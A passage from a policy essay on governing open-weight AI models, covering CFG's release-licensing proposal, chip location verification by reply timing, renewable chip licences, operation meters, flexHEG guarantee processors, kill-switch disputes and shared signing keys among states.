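Meta already does something similar by choice, setting tighter terms for its larger and more advanced models. It released Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The much larger Muse Spark Open has a custom licence with limited commercial terms, and Meta intends to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own framework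 and concluded that the model met its requirements for release. Commercial motives may explain much of the difference in terms. Under CFG's proposal, outsiders would set the thresholds that Meta now sets for itself.

The proposal's main weakness is that developers elsewhere can ignore it. Özcan and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in relation to weapons of mass destruction, yet by July 2025 DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure that danger, but a European rule that held back Mistral while Europeans downloaded DeepSeek would weaken Europe's developers and add little safety. For this reason, CFG wants the safety institutes to coordinate internationally, although it acknowledges that their priorities differ.

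Downloads limited to vetted users can also leak. CFG cites the medical database UK Biobank as a model for restricting access to trusted researchers. In April 2026 the British government said that sellers on a Chinese shopping site had advertised data about UK Biobank's volunteers, apparently obtained through research institutions with approved access. UK Biobank could suspend those institutions, but it couldn't be sure of recovering every copy. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but it keeps the researcher dependent on whoever runs it.

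Customers who want sovereignty may object to the vetting. A foreign ministry that has to prove its credentials to an American company, or to an institute in London, is still subject to foreign control, though only once, because nobody could switch off its copy afterwards. But CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which could leave most of the world without access to them. CFG also suggests protecting the specialised data that someone would need to make an open model dangerous. This would suit biology models trained on filtered data, and the ministry could still run its model as it likes.

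## Controls built into chips

A model's licence can be enforced only against people who can be found and sued. A control built into a chip would apply to anyone who uses the chip and to any model they run on it, including an open-weight model downloaded under a false name. Chips could report their location, stop working unless the owner renews a licence for the chip, or check each job against agreed rules. So far, only location reporting has become a commercial product for AI chips.

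Two American reports from January 2024 set out much of the thinking. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a small security module on AI chips for data centres and noted that leading chips already had many of the necessary parts. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* examined renewable licences and a "fixed set" design, in which a chip communicates at full speed only with a limited group of other chips. Both reports were mainly about export controls and foreign rivals training powerful models, so the designs don't always suit preventing misuse of a finished model. A fixed set could obstruct a large training run, for example, but a finished model can run on a few chips, such as the eight GPUs in Google's connected Gemini server.

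### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A trusted server can work out the greatest distance at which a chip could be:

1. The server, whose own location is known, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer put there, and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took.

Nothing travels faster than light, and the signal had to go there and back, so the distance *d* satisfies

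d ≤ c × t / 2

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit. If several servers time the chip's answers, each limit gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

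The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, as long as the key has stayed in the chip. A slow reply may mean smuggling or a congested network. Researchers have extracted the keys that attest enclaves, and an owner who did the same with the chip's key could put a copy on a computer next to the trusted server.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so small delays affect the estimate. That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The chip's location also doesn't show who is using it,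 and the user may be a customer on another continent.

A chip on an isolated network can't respond to remote checks. A foreign ministry that keeps its model offline would have to admit inspectors or connect the machine from time to time.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025. The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency.

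The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is probably a few per cent of the total at most, since Nvidia had shipped millions of Blackwell chips alone by October 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for the Blackwell generation and the newer Vera Rubin generation.

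The announcement doesn't mention organisations that buy chips for their own use. The requirement would seem to cover a ministry that rents machines from a European neocloud, but not a bank with its own servers. The tool can work without reading prompts, but server data might reveal when the ministry was unusually busy. The neocloud might also have trouble showing this data to American auditors if the data counts as telemetry under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

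The US Congress may soon require location checks by law. The first draft of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require them for advanced chips before export. A version that reached the House Rules Committee (2025) in August extended this to a year. A House committee has approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

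On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including the chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described this as the last approval the bills needed to be included. Congress still has to pass the defence bill. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would now let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A companion bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

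Another draft on file with the House Rules Committee accepted on-site audits, timed signals, or certificates from a company headquartered in the United States. Certificates were valid only if that company or its subsidiaries kept continuous control of the chips. An American cloud company could meet that condition in its European data centres with some paperwork, but a European ministry with its own machines could not. If the final text keeps this distinction, a customer that self-hosts to be independent of American cloud companies will face more inspection than one that rents from them.

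Accounts of the industry's position conflict on whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Fleet Intelligence suggests that tracking is feasible when the chips' owner cooperates. Tracking chips held by a smuggler with a laboratory is much harder, and neither side's statement establishes whether it can be done.

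A chip's location doesn't identify its user, so a separate rule, in force since 19 November, covers who uses the computing power. Overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply more than a set amount of it to companies based in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. Faisal also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating chips. Such lists could help catch a Chinese company renting chips through a known subsidiary, but not a criminal who rents them under a false name.

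### Licences that a chip has to renew

A location check produces information, whereas a renewable licence can stop the chip. RAND called its version "offline licensing", because the chip needs no permanent connection. It could work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds the licensor's public key into the chip, along with a counter that the owner can't turn back.
2. The chip produces its identity number and a fresh random number, which the owner sends to the licensor.
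3. The licensor signs a message containing both numbers and an allowance of time or operations.
4. The chip checks the signature and works until it has used up the allowance.
5. Without a new licence, it slows down or stops.

An official could carry these messages to an isolated server on a memory stick, as with the leased key for an encrypted model. But that key affects only one vendor's model, while a chip licence affects everything the chip runs, so the licence would give outsiders a way to revoke access to open weights, which no developer has today. It would also remove much of the appeal of open weights to governments, since a ministry could keep its copy of GLM-5.2 but lose the ability to run it.

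Some of the technology for these controls already exists. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys an activation licence, though the licence doesn't need renewing. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie published a design that would add renewable licences to some existing AI chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. This would be quicker than designing a new chip, but less secure against someone who attacks the hardware. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect.

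Chip licences are an imprecise way to respond to misuse. The licensor receives renewal requests but has no record of what anyone asked the model, so somebody else has to discover the misuse. Even then, a neocloud may move a customer's work between thousands of chips that it also rents to hospitals and universities. Refusing to renew the licences for those chips would cut off everyone who uses them. The neocloud could cut off only the customer responsible by closing their account, if it were willing to.

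### What a meter would count

A licence could allow a number of operations instead of a number of days. For each token, a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, which makes about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. A licence for 10²¹ operations would therefore allow

10²¹ / (8 × 10¹⁰) = 1.25 × 10¹⁰

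or 12.5 billion tokens. Long prompts require extra operations, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Thomson Reuters' own system has averaged about 9,250 tokens per request. At that rate the licence would cover some 1.35 million requests, or about 16 days' work at one request per second.

The meter can't distinguish medical use from malware, because explaining a cancer drug and writing an exploit require the same kind of arithmetic. Someone who needed ten million tokens to hack a hospital would use less than a thousandth of the licence. With a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, the same licence would cover about 167 billion tokens.

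Fine-tuning would also use little of the licence. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to restore the biology knowledge they had filtered out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. That comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a little over 1% of the licence.

Meters are better at revealing very large jobs. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would use up 10,000 of these licences, and the licensor could ask why anyone wanted so many. The licensor might also have reason to ask about a sudden rise in a small department's use, though the department could just have started using AI agents.

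A meter might also help with taxation. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a tax on AI use, with cloud companies counting the tokens. They list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem, since no cloud company stands between the user and the model. A chip could count the tokens instead, but counting operations would be easier. Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, but they consider a tax on operations riskier for innovation than one on tokens.

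### A security module that checks the job

A chip that could examine the job itself might avoid some of these problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. A "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip would check how people use the chip, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering.

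Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare several ways of building this, including retrofits and changes to firmware. In their "interlock" design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data going into and out of the AI chip. A rule could then work as follows:

1. The parties agree on a rule, write it as a program and sign it.
2. The guarantee processor accepts the program only if it carries the required signatures.
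3. When a user starts a job, the processor inspects the data. It might compute a fingerprint of the model's weights, for instance, or add up the operations.
4. If the job satisfies the rule, the processor lets it run. It can also sign a statement to that effect, which need not include any prompts.
5. If the job breaks the rule, the processor blocks it. If somebody opens the enclosure, the module erases its keys.

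One such rule might allow only approved models and require every prompt to pass through an approved classifier. Users of an open-weight model then couldn't remove this safeguard, much as an attested enclave could make a classifier compulsory for a closed model. The classifier would still have weaknesses, including its reliance on users' claims that their security testing is authorised.

Recognising the model is also difficult. A list of forbidden models would be nearly useless if it relied on exact fingerprints, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A list of permitted models would be much harder to evade, but Thomson Reuters would have needed approval for every retrained version it wanted to try. The rule would also have to allow other work, such as weather forecasts and engineering simulations, that uses many of the same operations. A determined user could try to disguise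 a language model as one of these.

The flexHEG enclosure has a commercial precedent in the modules banks use to protect encryption keys, which erase their contents when someone opens them. Protecting a hot, fast AI chip this way is a harder engineering problem, and flexHEG as a whole is still a design.

| Control | Stage of development | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can stop | Which demands for sovereignty it threatens |
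|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | In commercial use | Roughly where the chip is | Nothing, unless a failed check carries a penalty | Confidentiality, slightly |
| Renewable licence | Related features on sale; designs for AI chips | That the chip is in use, and perhaps how much | Everything on the chip | Continuity |
| Flexible guarantee | Design | Whether a job satisfied the rule | Jobs that break the rule | Freedom to decide uses; continuity too if others can change the rule |

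### The H20 and the kill switch

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

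Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could use such features to get into the chips. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this because it wanted to keep selling in China, but the argument is a good one against a secret shutdown command, since anyone who stole the command could disable thousands of chips at once.

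The argument is weaker against a licence scheme whose design is public. A thief with the licensor's signing key could keep unlicensed chips running but could not directly stop licensed ones. To stop those, an attacker would have to block renewals until the current licences ran out, and a hospital would probably notice in time to complain. A fault in the licensing service is a bigger worry, because it could eventually stop every chip that depended on the service.

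Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict Nvidia's 2025 position, since reporting a chip's location is different from shutting it down, but location reporting could lead to shutdown controls. As introduced, the Chip Security Act also called for a study of further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. A foreign customer might reasonably ask who would decide that a chip had been acquired illegally.

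American groups have raised the objection on behalf of allies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could make chips less secure and put allied countries that rely on US technology at risk. Allied governments seem to have said much less in public. The EU's proposed limits on remote off-switches in foreign software suggest that these governments would dislike a renewable licence, but the proposal excludes hardware, so it might not cover a licence check inside a chip.

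Even a government friendly to the United States would have reasons similar to China's to worry about chip licences. The US order of June 2026 took two models offline, but customers still had many others to use. An order to withhold chip licences from a country could eventually stop every model running on those chips, including open-weight models that its government had adopted as a precaution.

### Sharing the keys

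Supporters of chip controls can reply that no single country has to hold the keys. Petrie and Aarne see flexHEG as a possible basis for international treaties on AI development. Several states could each hold a signing key, and the chip could accept a licence or a new rule only if enough of them had signed it.

Suppose *n* states hold keys and a renewal needs *k* signatures. A group that wants to cut off a customer then needs at least

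n − k + 1

states to withhold their signatures. With five states and three required signatures, three would have to refuse, so the United States could not stop a French ministry's chips alone. If a renewal needed only two signatures, four states would have to refuse. That would protect the ministry better, but two lenient governments could keep a criminal data centre running against the wishes of the other three. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop a dangerous user, and any one of them could also stop the ministry.

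The states could agree on separate rules for governments, so that a ministry's chips needed only its own state's signature. This would fully satisfy the ministry, but it would exempt state hackers, who are among the users providers most want to stop. A delay might be a better compromise. If the other states could refuse renewal only after a hearing, and the chips kept working in the meantime, a sudden order from Washington would have little effect, but the same would be true of an urgent and justified order.

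Shared signatures protect the customer only if nobody can bypass them. If Nvidia alone could approve new firmware, an American order to Nvidia might override the treaty. The same group of states would have to sign all firmware updates, including urgent security fixes. Even then, new chips and spare parts would come from a company under US jurisdiction.

An open design would let every buyer look for hidden commands. But the buyer also has to know that the chip in its server matches the published design, and the only thorough way to check may be to take some chips apart. If a fraction *f* of a shipment has been altered and inspectors examine *s* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

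1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If one chip in a hundred is altered, inspecting 100 chips gives a 63% chance of finding one and inspecting 300 gives 95%, assuming inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. Inspection destroys the chips, and while a large cloud company could perhaps afford to lose 300, a ministry that has bought 64 could not. A hostile manufacturer might also alter only the ministry's order. Several countries could share a laboratory, but it would have to keep sampling each buyer's deliveries. Britain's inspection centre for Huawei equipment had trouble confirming even that the software it examined was the software in use.

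These arrangements would make a unilateral shutdown less likely and more visible. But they would take years to negotiate, and the states that most distrust each other would have to agree on what counts as misuse.

### Chips and models that escape the controls

New controls do little about chips already in use. A manufacturer can add some features through firmware, but a smuggler won't install an update that might disable their hardware. Even a law that required licences in every new chip would leave older chips running for years. Those chips would gradually become less useful for training the largest models, but they could still run existing models.

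Another gap is that controls built into American chips don't cover chips made in other countries. Huawei already sells AI processors, and strict American controls would give it a good selling point with foreign buyers. Some would accept a slower chip that the US government couldn't switch off, although they would then depend on China instead. An agreement among all the major manufacturers could close this gap, but China would have to trust the controls it objected to in 2025.

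Many useful models also run without specialised chips. A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Muse Glimmer, takes up about 15 gigabytes if each weight is stored in four bits, which fits in a well-equipped gaming computer. To control such models, a government would have to license ordinary graphics cards and laptops, which would affect a huge number of people with no connection to AI misuse.

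The controls would matter most for the largest open models. Few attackers own the 64 or more chips recommended for Kimi K3, so a licence could pressure the companies that rent out such chips. But smaller models keep improving, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on consumer hardware matched the abilities of the best models within about a year. A chip control might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months, after which people could run a comparable model on machines the control didn't cover.
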